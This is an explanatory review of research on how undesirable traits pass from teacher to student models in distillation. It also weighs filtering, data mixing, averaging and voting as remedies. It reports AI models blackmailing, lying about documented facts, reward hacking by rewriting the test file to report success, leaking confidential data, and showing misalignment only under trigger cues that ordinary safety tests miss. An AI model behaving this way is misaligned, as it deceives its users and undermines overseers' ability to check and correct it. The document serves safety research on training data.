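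The repairs gave the same result as in the Gemini study. Deleting the 844 prompts related to role-play left Nemotron's blackmail rate at 26%. Replacing the answers to those prompts with answers from the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B, which blackmails in only 2% of runs, cut the rate to 8.7%. This is still higher than Nemotron's rate before training, but that rate is based on only seven cases of blackmail in 150 runs, so the remaining difference is uncertain.

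In the third experiment, the teacher was the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B. When asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or the treatment of the Uyghurs, it often refuses or repeats the Chinese government's position, and an AI judge found that it actively lied in about 44% of cases. The student, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1% of the documented facts before training. After training on Qwen's answers to ordinary prompts, it denied about 35%, even though the researcher had removed everything a classifier flagged as sensitive in relation to China.

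That filter flagged only four of the 20,000 answers, so the student must have learned its behavior from answers on other topics. Early follow-up work suggests that answers on general political subjects may be responsible, which would make this a case of semantic transfer from a related topic.

To repair the student, the researcher wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the 20,000. The student's rate of denial rose to 48% when Qwen answered the new prompts and fell to about 5% when Gemma 3 27B answered them. Both students otherwise saw the same data, including all of Qwen's other answers, so Gemma's honest answers, about 3% of the second student's data, outweighed the effect of the rest.

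This repair took only 660 prompts, but it depends on knowing what to repair. The prompts covered the same general subject as the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the student became more honest about other political subjects. The researcher describes such fixes as "whack-a-mole".

### A disposition in correct science answers

The teachers in these experiments differed in many ways besides the trait, including writing style and general ability. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, isolated the trait by making opposite versions of the same teacher. They trained Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios that each ended in a decision. One version learned to accept a risk of harm to people to reach its goal, and the other learned to avoid the harm. Both versions kept their general abilities, and neither became significantly more willing to follow harmful requests.

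The teachers then answered science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version answered correctly at least once, and used one correct answer from each. Students from three model lines trained on these answers. They then took a test in which an AI agent must choose between an operational goal and human safety. The table shows how often the teachers and two of the students avoided the harmful option.

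| Model tested | Harm-accepting version | Unmodified version | Harm-avoiding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (the teacher itself) | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Students built on IBM's Granite, which is from a different family than the Qwen teacher, still differed by 23 percentage points depending on which version of Qwen had taught them. The difference was 28 points for the Qwen2.5 students, which share the teacher's brand name but not its base model. The third student, Ministral-8B, showed the same ordering.

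Transfer from a Mistral teacher was weaker, and Granite students behaved much alike whichever version of Mistral taught them. The strength of the teacher's trait doesn't explain this, because the two Mistral versions differed almost as much as the two Qwen versions did. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. The trait was also fairly narrow, as the students' readiness to comply with harmful requests did not consistently follow the teacher's.

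It is hard to explain how a correct answer to a science question can pass on an attitude to human safety. The attitude was transmitted partly through the divergence tokens, where the two versions of the teacher would have chosen different words. These made up about 2% of the text and included ordinary words such as "how", "rather" and "outcome". Leaving them out of the training signal reduced the gap between the Granite students from 23 to 10 points, and between the Qwen2.5 students from 28 to 20. Leaving out the same number of other tokens did not noticeably reduce either gap.

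As with the filtered preferences, it isn't clear whether these words carry faint associations that any model can learn or patterns that are only partly shared between families. The masking isn't a practical defense for most developers because it requires two copies of the teacher that differ only in the trait.

Paraphrasing the teachers' answers was less reliable than replacing them. Tang and Yen had each of the three student models reword the answers, then trained all three students on each reworded set. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained significantly more careful than the student of the harm-accepting one. When Granite was the student, the gap was 22 points with answers reworded by Qwen2.5, 15 with Ministral's rewordings and 7 with its own. The successful repairs in the blackmail experiments used new answers written from the prompts alone. When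 Tang and Yen replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unmodified teacher's, their students avoided harm more often, with no significant loss of accuracy.

Further safety training helped but did not erase the teacher's influence. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 66% of the time, up from 28%. The student of the unmodified teacher reached 73% with the same training. The disposition also passed to students through on-policy distillation. Granite students avoided harm 33% of the time when the harm-accepting teacher graded their text and 43% when the harm-avoiding teacher did.

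### Openly expressed quirks

Openly expressed behavior also crosses between families, as expected. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They then had OLMo models teach Gemma students and vice versa, using different base models to avoid subliminal learning. The table shows how often each model displayed the quirk on relevant prompts, for one of the several ways they made the teachers.

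| Quirk | Direction | Student before training | Teacher | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake facts | Gemma to OLMo | 3.2% | 30.8% | 28.3% |
| Cake facts | OLMo to Gemma | 2.8% | 30.6% | 30.8% |
| Italian food | Gemma to OLMo | 3.0% | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Italian food | OLMo to Gemma | 2.8% | 11.5% | 10.8% |
| Submarines | Gemma to OLMo | 20.7% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| Submarines | OLMo to Gemma | 15.2% | 80.5% | 76.3% |

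The students' rates closely match their teachers' partly because Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the students' training to make them match. They wanted to compare how easily researchers could detect the same quirk in different models. The results show that a student can acquire a quirk at full strength from a teacher in another model family, but not how much of it the student would acquire in ordinary training.

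### When deleting the bad examples is enough

Deleting examples of a behavior can work when a developer can identify all of them and the behavior leaves little trace elsewhere. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it could edit the file that tested its solution. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 15,600 solutions that passed the test, but it had cheated in 1.2% of them, for example by changing the test to always report success.

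Students trained on these solutions hardly cheated at first. They were then rewarded for passing the test during reinforcement learning, and several began to cheat within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. Neither learned to cheat under the same reinforcement learning without first imitating o4-mini. The final Qwen2.5-7B model nearly always cheated by overriding the test, a method o4-mini had also used.

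Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated, even after the same preparation, but a smaller Llama model did learn to cheat from OpenAI models' examples. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues used smaller datasets in which 5% to 20% of the solutions cheated, and Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time.

Removing all cheating solutions before training kept Qwen2.5-7B's cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved more problems honestly than under any other countermeasure. An exact check of the arithmetic could identify every cheating solution, but no such check exists for a trait like a tendency to role-play. o4-mini also seems to have cheated only occasionally, when it couldn't find a solution, so its honest solutions may have contained little trace of the habit.

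The result was different when the teacher's prompt encouraged cheating throughout. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, GPT-4o-mini wrote code for problems that each included one incorrect test. The researchers instructed it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution by writing code that gave the wrong answer for the incorrect test. They kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and trained several OpenAI models on them without the instructions.

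After training, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. But every student cheated more than a copy trained on the same solutions with the original instructions left in place. The researchers concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal, because it reached models other than the one that wrote the data.

The solutions were honest, but half of the reasoning passages before them mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. In one passage, the model wrote that it could "build a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations", then solved the problem properly. The students probably learned to think about cheating from these passages. Training students on the code alone would test this, but the researchers had not done so.

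Agents that act through software tools raise a similar problem. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of an agent at work, some of whose actions were harmful, such as shutting down another agent's process. The records contained only actions and their results, with no written reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information in 4.6% of test runs before training on these records and 24.9% after. Training on the records with the harmful actions deleted led to nearly the same rate, 24.6%.

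When Gemini wrote harmless records from the start, the rate was 15.5%. The instruction to include harmful actions had evidently affected the rest of the record too, through either the choice of tools and their settings or the order of the steps. Deleting steps may also have left gaps, and an agent that skips steps might be a poor example.

The choice of writer also made some difference. Training on harmless records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for the same tasks gave a leaking rate of 11.0%, compared with 15.5% for Gemini's records. Dixit did not report how often the two writers themselves leak information, so it isn't clear that the student was copying a difference between them. Training on a public tool-use dataset raised the rate to 7.3%, so some of the increase may come from training on agent data in general. All of these rates come from repeated runs of one test prompt, which makes small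 differences less reliable.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher biased toward one unsafe action. The teacher carried out safe tasks that did not call for the action, and a strict keyword filter removed any mention of it. Students trained on the remaining records still acquired the bias. According to Dixit, the bias also transferred between model families.

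### A teacher without the trait, or a teacher from another family?

For behavioral traits, the evidence supports choosing a teacher that lacks the trait much better than it supports relying on a difference of family.

In the Gemini study, an outside teacher helped when its answers came from a better-behaved model. Gemma was also an outside teacher, but it raised Nemotron's blackmail rate to about five times what it had been. Tang and Yen provide the clearest evidence because they changed only the teacher's disposition, while the difference in family between Qwen and Granite stayed the same in every comparison. The Granite students became more or less careful in line with the teacher's disposition.

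Using a teacher from a different family may still reduce the transfer of behavior somewhat. In the reward-hacking experiment with OpenAI models, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, the model that had written the data. But most of these studies had no student that shared the teacher's base model, so they can't show how much stronger the transfer would have been with a shared base.

The open replication also shows why no single model can serve as the clean teacher for every trait. Gemma 3 27B taught distress to the Qwen student, but its answers made the Llama student honest about China. Answers from the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B removed most of Nemotron's blackmail but taught the Llama student to deny facts about China. A developer would need to test each candidate teacher for each trait that matters and might do best to use different teachers for different kinds of prompt. The role-play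 result complicates this, because the prompts that transmit a trait may not resemble the situations where it causes harm.

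## Does mixing data from several teachers dilute their traits?

Mixing teachers works best when only one of them has the trait, the others' answers replace some of its answers, and prompts don't reveal which teacher will answer them. Otherwise, a mixture can leave a trait at full strength. In some experiments, the student acquired a trait only when clean data was added.

### The dilution argument

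When a student trains on mixed data, its first training step is the weighted average of the steps that each teacher's data would produce alone. Let w₁ be the first teacher's share of the examples and t₁ the push toward a trait from that teacher's data, and so on for the others. The total push is then

w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ

The following table uses invented values for four teachers that each write a quarter of the data.

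| Trait | Teacher A | Teacher B | Teacher C | Teacher D | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Flattery | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Political slant | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blackmail, which only one teacher has, loses three-quarters of its push. Flattery, which all four share, loses nothing. The opposite political slants cancel.

This calculation is exact only for a single step, and a student's behavior may not be proportional to the push. Suppose a student's blackmail rate rises in proportion to the share of its data from a blackmailing teacher, but levels off at 80% once that share reaches 10%. Splitting the data equally among four teachers, one of which blackmails, then gives no protection, because that teacher's share is still 25%. The developer would need twenty equal teachers, each with a 5% share, to halve the rate. Another trait might appear only when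 more than 80% of the data comes from teachers that have it. One teacher without the trait could then prevent it by writing a quarter of the data.

*Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) describes a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model. Students trained on between 100 and 8,000 number sequences from a sycophantic teacher, one that agrees with users' false statements. Their measured sycophancy jumped to about 94% at around 250 sequences and stayed roughly level with more. This evidence is weak because the scores came from a program that compares sentences for similarity.

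### What happened in mixtures of fixed size

Google DeepMind mixed Gemini and Olmo answers in an experiment that tests the argument on behavioral traits, choosing the source for each prompt at random. It compared the results with a straight line between the all-Olmo student and the all-Gemini student, which is what proportional dilution predicts. Doubt about the date rose very smoothly with Gemini's share. The blackmail results were noisier, and it took fewer Gemini answers to produce blackmail than the line predicts. Replacing some of Gemini's answers therefore reduced blackmail by less than their share of the data would suggest.

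Gemini's answers to the 89 refused safety prompts were enough to raise the rate of blackmail, but they were not a random sample of its data. A student may learn more about how to act in a tense scenario from these answers than from ordinary ones, so a developer can't judge a teacher's influence by its share of the data alone.

The Olmo data already combined answers from two teachers, and the student trained on it was largely free of both traits. Google DeepMind doesn't report results for a student trained on either teacher's answers alone, so it isn't clear whether combining them helped.

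Dilution seems to work much better on number sequences. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier result from Schrodi's group, whose lead author also worked on the newer paper. Transfer nearly disappeared when an unbiased teacher supplied 25% of the data. If transfer had fallen only in proportion to the biased teacher's share of the data, three-quarters of it would have remained.

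Feng and colleagues diluted filtered prose in the same way, replacing some of a pro-Reagan teacher's answers to a fixed set of everyday prompts with clean ones. The students' preference for Reagan weakened in every LoRA setting and with full fine-tuning. When the share of biased answers was small enough, students named Reagan no more often than the untrained model did.

Replacing some of a teacher's data with a weaker model's answers can also reduce how much the student's abilities improve. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, the teacher was a Qwen3-30B model prompted to love owls, wolves or elephants, and the student was Llama-3.3-70B. Qwen answered everyday instructions and olympiad mathematics problems, and the researchers removed any answer that a keyword list or an AI judge connected with the animal. The Llama student still named the animal 34% of the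 time. The researchers then replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of Qwen's data with answers from the original Llama model. As Llama's share grew, both the animal preference and the student's gain in mathematics shrank, and the mixtures offered no better trade-off between the two than Qwen's data alone. A second teacher as capable as Qwen might avoid the loss in mathematics.

The difference between blackmail and number preferences may depend on how clearly the data express the trait. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) describes subliminal learning as recovering a signal from noisy data. In its experiments, the teacher's trait was a known steering vector. Students trained on the teacher's full probabilities recovered this vector almost perfectly from a few hundred examples, whereas demonstrations of subliminal learning usually use tens of thousands. If written numbers carry only a faint,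 noisy signal, replacing a quarter of them could be enough to lose it. Gemini's role-play answers may express the disposition openly, so that a few of them are enough. Testing both kinds of trait in the same mixtures would show whether this explanation is right. If it is, dilution should also protect less when students train on probabilities, because even a small share of the data would carry a clear signal.

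### Replacing a teacher's data or adding to it

In all of these mixtures, each answer from a new source replaced one from the original teacher. A developer who uses more teachers to build a larger dataset adds new answers and keeps the original ones. Suppose a teacher with an unwanted trait has already written 10,000 examples.

| Training data | Examples from the original teacher | Its share of the data |
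|---|---|---|
| Original teacher only | 10,000 | 100% |
| Replace three-quarters with other teachers' examples | 2,500 | 25% |
| Add 30,000 examples from other teachers | 10,000 | 25% |

Replacing some of the original teacher's examples with other teachers' and adding other teachers' examples to the full set give the original teacher the same share of the data. But after adding, the student still trains on all 10,000 original examples, and in one pass through the data they push it toward the trait about as much as before. The trait weakens only if the new examples counteract that effect, for instance by showing ordinary behavior in the same situations.

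The number of different examples has a large effect by itself. Feng and colleagues found that LoRA students with many trainable weights barely acquired a cat preference from 10,000 number sequences. Repeating those sequences 40 times helped less than making two passes over 25,800 different ones. With 500,000 sequences, students acquired the preference strongly in every setting, including full fine-tuning. So a biased teacher that writes only a quarter of a very large dataset may still supply more than enough examples to transmit the trait.

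Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, varied the number of distinct examples but kept the amount of training the same, at about 300,000 examples per student, counting repeats. The last column measures how much more probable the teacher's favorite became than the alternatives, on a logarithmic scale.

| Different examples | Passes over the data | Strength of the trait |
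|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 2.0 |
| 20,000 | 15 | 6.7 |
| 60,000 | 5 | 7.4 |

Cutting the dataset from 60,000 examples to 20,000 weakened the trait by only 10%, while cutting it from 20,000 to 10,000 weakened it by about 70%. Removing half of a teacher's examples from a small dataset may therefore weaken the trait much more than removing two-thirds from a large one. The experiment replaced the missing examples with repeats, and using clean examples instead might have weakened the trait further.

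Dong and colleagues saw a similar effect with a harmful trait. They prompted a Qwen teacher to be evil and had it write number sequences to train students with the same base model. AI judges rated 10.7% of the students' answers unsafe after 10,000 sequences, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for the control.

More data also strengthened a trait that crossed between families. A Qwen teacher, told that it was GPT, wrote number sequences for a Gemma student. Among the model names the researchers compared, GPT was not the student's most probable answer after 50,000 sequences, but it was after 100,000. A pilot test on a small sample of an outside teacher's data could therefore miss a trait that appears in the full run.

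These results suggest that repeating a smaller set of examples from one teacher is an easier alternative to adding more teachers. In the experiment with the animal-loving Qwen teacher, training the Llama student on 1,000 different examples 16 times each, instead of 16,000 examples once, cut its animal preference from 34% to 2%. Its mathematical ability improved just as much. The researchers suspect that students memorize the wording of repeated examples instead of learning the faint pattern behind them, but they don't know whether the method would work against misalignment.

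### When clean data make a trait stronger

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can help a trait transfer to the student. They instructed a Qwen3-8B model to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user named Michael. The resulting lists contained no German, and a student trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction. A student trained on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

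Extra training doesn't explain the change, because training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German. The effect also appeared when the dataset size was fixed at 30,000 lists. The rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when the German-speaking teacher had written 30% of the lists, and was zero when it had written all or none of them.

Clean data can change what the student associates with the trait. In the original lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the student can link the teacher's influence to either. The task is more prominent, so the student links the influence mostly to that. Ordinary questions don't involve continuing numbers, so the trait never shows. The clean lists contain the same task without the teacher's influence, so only the name still predicts that influence. The student then answers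 in German whenever the name appears.

Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. If p is the number of trait-bearing examples and m the number of clean ones, the student shows a fraction L of the trait when a prompt contains the name:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm))

Here q measures how closely the clean task resembles the original one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c represent the student's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the name. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 trait-bearing examples and no clean ones, this gives

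L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task gives

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

If the clean examples are unrelated to the original task, q is zero and L stays at 0.03. This matches an experiment in which the German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instruction data. Since the researchers chose the constants for illustration, the close match to the measured 72% isn't evidence for the model. The model also doesn't explain why a student built on Gemma learned the trait without any clean data once it had about 50,000 trait-bearing examples.

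The same thing happened with worse behavior. Clarke and colleagues trained students on examples of reward hacking, each with a system prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. Such prompts are meant to stop the student from adopting the behavior in general. When all the training examples were of this kind, 6.7% of the student's answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% were of this kind and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt the rate was only 4.5%, so a normal safety test would have found nothing.

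Changing the teacher's family might not prevent this. In another experiment, the examples that carried the trait were outdated bird names from an 1838 book, so the student had no teacher to share weights with. Adding current bird names for other users made a Qwen student much more likely to talk like someone from the nineteenth century when the prompt mentioned Michael.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a related problem with training on insecure code, which can make a student broadly misaligned. Mixing benign data with the code hid the misalignment instead of removing it. The student behaved well in typical tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from its training.

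A teacher ensemble could create these conditions by accident. Developers often combine specialist teachers, using one model for mathematics examples and others for code or conversation. If the mathematics teacher has an unwanted trait, mathematics could have the same role as the name Michael, with the other teachers' answers supplying the contrast. Clarke and colleagues warn that the student might then show the trait only on mathematical prompts, and a general evaluation could miss it. They haven't tested this with actual specialist teachers.

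This also explains why adding clean data could help in Schrodi's experiments but do harm in these. In all nine versions of the German experiment where Clarke and colleagues tried it, removing the names from the prompts eliminated the German answers, even where the rate had been above 90%. Dilution is therefore safer when every teacher answers the same mix of prompts, assigned at random. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing tags and templates that identify the source of an example, but leave testing this to later work.

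Assigning prompts to teachers at random gives up some of the benefit of using specialist teachers for different kinds of prompt. Specialization worked in the open-model repair, where Gemma's answers about China made a Llama student more honest. In that case, the teacher without the trait answered the prompts where the trait mattered. Specialization is most dangerous when only the teacher with the trait answers a particular kind of prompt.

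### When the teachers have different traits

Traits can compete, but the dilution argument treats each one separately. Dong and colleagues prompted one Qwen teacher to prefer both an animal and a plant, then trained students on its number sequences. The preference mentioned first in the prompt transferred about as strongly as it would have alone, while the other was weaker until the dataset became large. They then combined 30,000 sequences from a teacher whose prompt put the animal first with 30,000 from a teacher whose prompt put the plant first. Students trained on this mixture acquired the two preferences more evenly. Combining teachers with different traits can therefore give a student both traits.

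In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested 100 pairs of favorite colors, again with both preferences in one teacher's prompt. They labeled half of the pairs "aligned" because the two colors changed the teacher's internal activations in similar ways, and labeled the other half "opposed". They compared each student with a control student whose teacher was prompted to love two unnamed colors. Gains are in nats, and a gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

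| Result for the two colors | Aligned pairs | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain per color | 1.7 nats | 1.7 nats |
| Average gap between the two colors | 3.0 nats | 5.4 nats |
| Both gained | 44% | 34% |
| One gained and one lost | 22% | 58% |
| Both lost | 34% | 8% |

When the preferences were opposed, one color tended to win. The average gain for those pairs should have been smaller if the preferences had simply canceled. An ensemble whose teachers lean in opposite directions could likewise produce a student that leans strongly in one of them, and the developer might not be able to predict which. However, the average depends on which colors were in the sample. Giving each color equal weight lowered it to 0.5 nats for opposed pairs and raised it to 2.2 nats for aligned pairs.

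In a smaller set of selected examples, Zhao and Zhong added colors to the prompt of a teacher that loved red. Each row represents a separate student.

| Colors the teacher loved | Gain for red (nats) |
|---|---|
| Red | 8.8 |
| Red, scarlet | 10.2 |
| Red, scarlet, crimson | 8.6 |
| Red, scarlet, crimson, vermilion | 7.5 |
| Red, cerulean | 5.1 |
| Red, cerulean, azure | −1.3 |
| Red, cerulean, azure, vermilion | 0.8 |

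If the gain for red were divided by the number of colors, it would be 4.4 with two, 2.9 with three and 2.2 with four. It stayed far above those values when the other colors were shades of red. Adding two shades of blue eliminated the gain, and then adding vermilion partly restored it. Dilution therefore depends on how the preferences are related as well as how many there are.

These students had one training run each, and one teacher's prompt contained all the colors. Separate teachers would each express a single preference at full strength in their own examples, so the preferences might compete differently in the student. Both studies of competing traits also concern harmless preferences.

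### When the teachers have the same trait

Averaging can't remove a trait that all the teachers share, and it removes less of a trait that they only tend to share. Suppose each teacher departs from the ideal on some trait by a random amount with a typical size of s, and the correlation between any two teachers is r. Then the average of n teachers departs from the ideal by typically

s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) r)

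With four unrelated teachers, this is half of s. It rises to 0.79s if the four have a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.96s if the correlation is 0.9. Adding more teachers helps little when they are correlated, since even a hundred with a correlation of 0.5 would leave 0.71s.

Real models are likely to be correlated because their developers train them on much of the same web text and want them to be helpful in similar ways. Some also train on each other's outputs. Olmo 3 learned partly from DeepSeek R1's answers, so an ensemble of the two would be less diverse than it appears. Even models with unrelated weights can share opinions. Those from several Chinese companies, for example, might all repeat the same official position on Taiwan.

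Google DeepMind's comparison of teachers suggests that the amount of overlap between teachers depends on the trait. Mixing its four sources could dilute blackmail and date doubt, which varied with the source, but would probably make little difference to negative emotion, which hardly varied.

Teachers with different traits can also push a student in the same direction. Zhao and Zhong trained a student on numbers from a teacher that preferred vermilion. Compared with a control student, its log-probability of naming red rose by 10.9 nats, and of naming vermilion by only 0.2. In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher preference and experimental setting, some other candidate gained more than the teacher's favorite. Dong and colleagues similarly found that when data were scarce, teachers that preferred various big cats tended to produce students that preferred lions. Students usually came to prefer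 the teacher's animal only with more examples.

These relationships between traits are partly shared across model families. Zhao and Zhong grouped related cities, colors and animals and measured how strongly each group's data promoted the others in five models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. The typical correlation between two models' patterns was 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colors and 0.46 for animals. Each student shared its teacher's base, so these tests don't show how an ensemble of outside teachers would behave. But if the pattern holds for such an ensemble, a teacher that prefers crimson and another that prefers vermilion could together produce a student that prefers red. A developer who compared only the teachers' stated favorites would miss that their preferences were related.

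## Does it help to average or vote over teachers' answers?

Combining several teachers' answers to the same prompt can nearly eliminate a strong trait that only one of them has, but it doesn't remove a trait that most of them share. Voting can give the best protection but is practical only for short answers. AI companies train models with many teachers, but they usually assign each prompt to a single teacher, and those teachers usually come from the student's own base model.

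### Three ways to combine teachers

Suppose three teachers answer a question with two possible answers, one of which expresses a trait. Teacher A has the trait and gives that answer 90% of the time. Teachers B and C each give it 1% of the time.

One option is to average the probabilities:

(0.9 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 3 ≈ 0.307

A student that learned this average would give the trait answer about 31% of the time. Picking one of the three teachers at random for each prompt would produce the same rate, so averaging probabilities removes no more of the trait than mixing the teachers' data evenly.

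Another option is to average the logarithms of the probabilities. This is the same as multiplying the three probabilities and taking the cube root, which gives 0.045 for the trait answer and 0.461 for the other. These don't add up to 1, so we divide by their sum:

0.045 / (0.045 + 0.461) ≈ 0.089

The rate falls to about 9% because B and C assign the answer a very low probability, and multiplying by a tiny probability nearly rules an answer out.

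In a vote, each teacher gives one answer and the student trains on the majority's choice. The trait answer wins if A gives it and at least one other teacher agrees, or if B and C both give it without A:

0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) + 0.1 × 0.01² ≈ 0.018

The table shows how the three methods compare when the teachers' probabilities change.

| Trait answer's probability for A, B and C | Average of probabilities | Average of log-probabilities | Majority vote |
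|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 1%, 1% | 30.7% | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| 90%, 90%, 1% | 60.3% | 48.3% | 81.2% |
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 97.2% |
| 99.99%, 1%, 1% | 34.0% | 50.2% | 2.0% |
| 52%, 50%, 50% | 50.7% | 50.7% | 51.0% |

When two of the three teachers have the trait, none of the methods removes it, and voting makes the result worse than picking a teacher at random. When all three have it, the vote produces the trait answer more often than any teacher would alone. Voting exaggerates whatever most teachers usually do, so it can reduce a shared trait that shows only occasionally. If each teacher gave the trait answer 10% of the time, the majority would give it 2.8% of the time.

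A weakness of averaging log-probabilities is that one extremely confident teacher can outweigh two fairly confident ones. Raising A's probability from 90% to 99.99% moves the averaged result from 9% to 50% but hardly changes the vote.

Voting helps less against the slight tilts that seem to carry traits through number sequences. If A gives an answer 52% of the time and the others give it 50% of the time, averaging leaves a third of A's tilt and voting leaves half. A's vote matters only when B and C disagree, which is rare when both are 99% sure of the same answer but happens half the time when each chooses between two answers at random. Actual number sequences also have hundreds of possible values at each step, so three teachers would often give three different numbers, with no majority.

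### PATE: one vote per teacher

In 2017, years before anyone studied inherited traits, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), a data privacy method that limits a single teacher's influence. They designed it to train models on sensitive data, such as medical records, without revealing whose records are in the data.

*Individualized PATE* (2022) explains the procedure. A developer divides the private records among many teachers and trains each teacher only on its own part. Each teacher then votes for one label for every item in a public dataset. A program adds random noise to the vote counts, and the label with the highest noisy count wins. The student trains on the public items with these labels and never has access to the private records.

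Each record affects only one teacher, so changing a record can move at most one vote. Suppose 100 teachers vote 70 to 30 that a scan shows pneumonia, and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 10. Pneumonia wins 99.8% of the time. If a change to one patient's record makes the vote 69 to 31, it wins 99.6% of the time, so the label reveals almost nothing about that patient. If the vote were 51 to 49, moving one vote would cut the rate from 56% to 50%, so the label would reveal more.

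*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) labels only selected items, because privacy loss is lowest and the label is more likely to be correct when the teachers agree. In the version that *DPlis* (2021) describes, the program releases a label only if the leading vote count, with noise added, passes a threshold.

The formal guarantee, called differential privacy, is that the labels would be almost as likely if any one record had been different. The calculation bounds the effect of changing a single vote, so it would also limit how much one teacher with an unusual disposition could affect a label. But it doesn't limit the effect of a disposition that many teachers share. If all 100 teachers started from a base model with a political slant, most of them might vote for the slanted label. No single record would be responsible, so the privacy guarantee would still hold. That label would also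 be more likely to pass the threshold, because the teachers agree on it.

The protection against a single odd teacher also weakens as the number of labels grows, since each label can reveal a little more. In the number experiments, students typically trained on 10,000 or more examples. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) showed that the noise itself lets information about the votes leak, and that adding more noise makes the paper's attack easier. A student that trains on many noisy labels might also pick up the leanings of a minority of teachers, because noise sometimes lets the minority's label win.

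### Why voting doesn't suit long answers

PATE needs a fixed list of labels because it counts votes. If three teachers explain how a vaccine works, they will write three different texts, and each text will get one vote.

For questions with a short final answer, a developer could have the teachers vote on the answer, then train the student on an explanation from one of the teachers in the majority. The explanation would still carry that teacher's wording and choice of content. In the science experiment by Tang and Yen, all the training answers were correct, so a vote would have been unanimous, but the students still picked up the teacher's attitude to harm.

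The teachers could instead vote on each next token, given the same text so far. Two ordinary teachers could then overrule the third at the few places where its trait changes its choice of word. This would require running every teacher at every step, and it is simplest if they share a tokenizer. Teachers from different families would also often choose different words for reasons unrelated to any trait, which would leave many positions without a majority. Tang and Yen left out the tokens on which their two teachers disagreed, which narrowed the gap between their students but didn't close it. A token vote would replace those tokens instead of leaving them out, so it might do better, but no one has tried it on this problem.

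A developer could also have another model judge the complete answers and pick the best one, but the judge might then pass on its own traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students wrote their own answers and learned from a judge's scores, and in some cases they acquired the judge's hidden trait. The transfer disappeared when the researchers removed only the difference between the scores of the two judges they compared. However, the same pair of traits could transfer to one student and not to another. This is a smaller worry than training on a biased teacher's text, but a judge still needs the same checks as a teacher.

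### How AI companies use many teachers

In 2026, many developers reported using multi-teacher on-policy distillation. They first fine-tune a general model, then use reinforcement learning to train several copies of it, each in a single field such as mathematics or programming. Finally, a student answers prompts from all the fields, and the copy trained in each prompt's field grades the student's tokens.

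Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among other models whose developers adopted the method. It also notes that most implementations choose the teacher by the prompt's subject rather than averaging or voting.

One reason for this is that it takes less computation. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists with 250 billion weights each. Each prompt goes to exactly one of them. Having all twelve grade every answer would require twelve times as much grading. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same arrangement with seven specialists.

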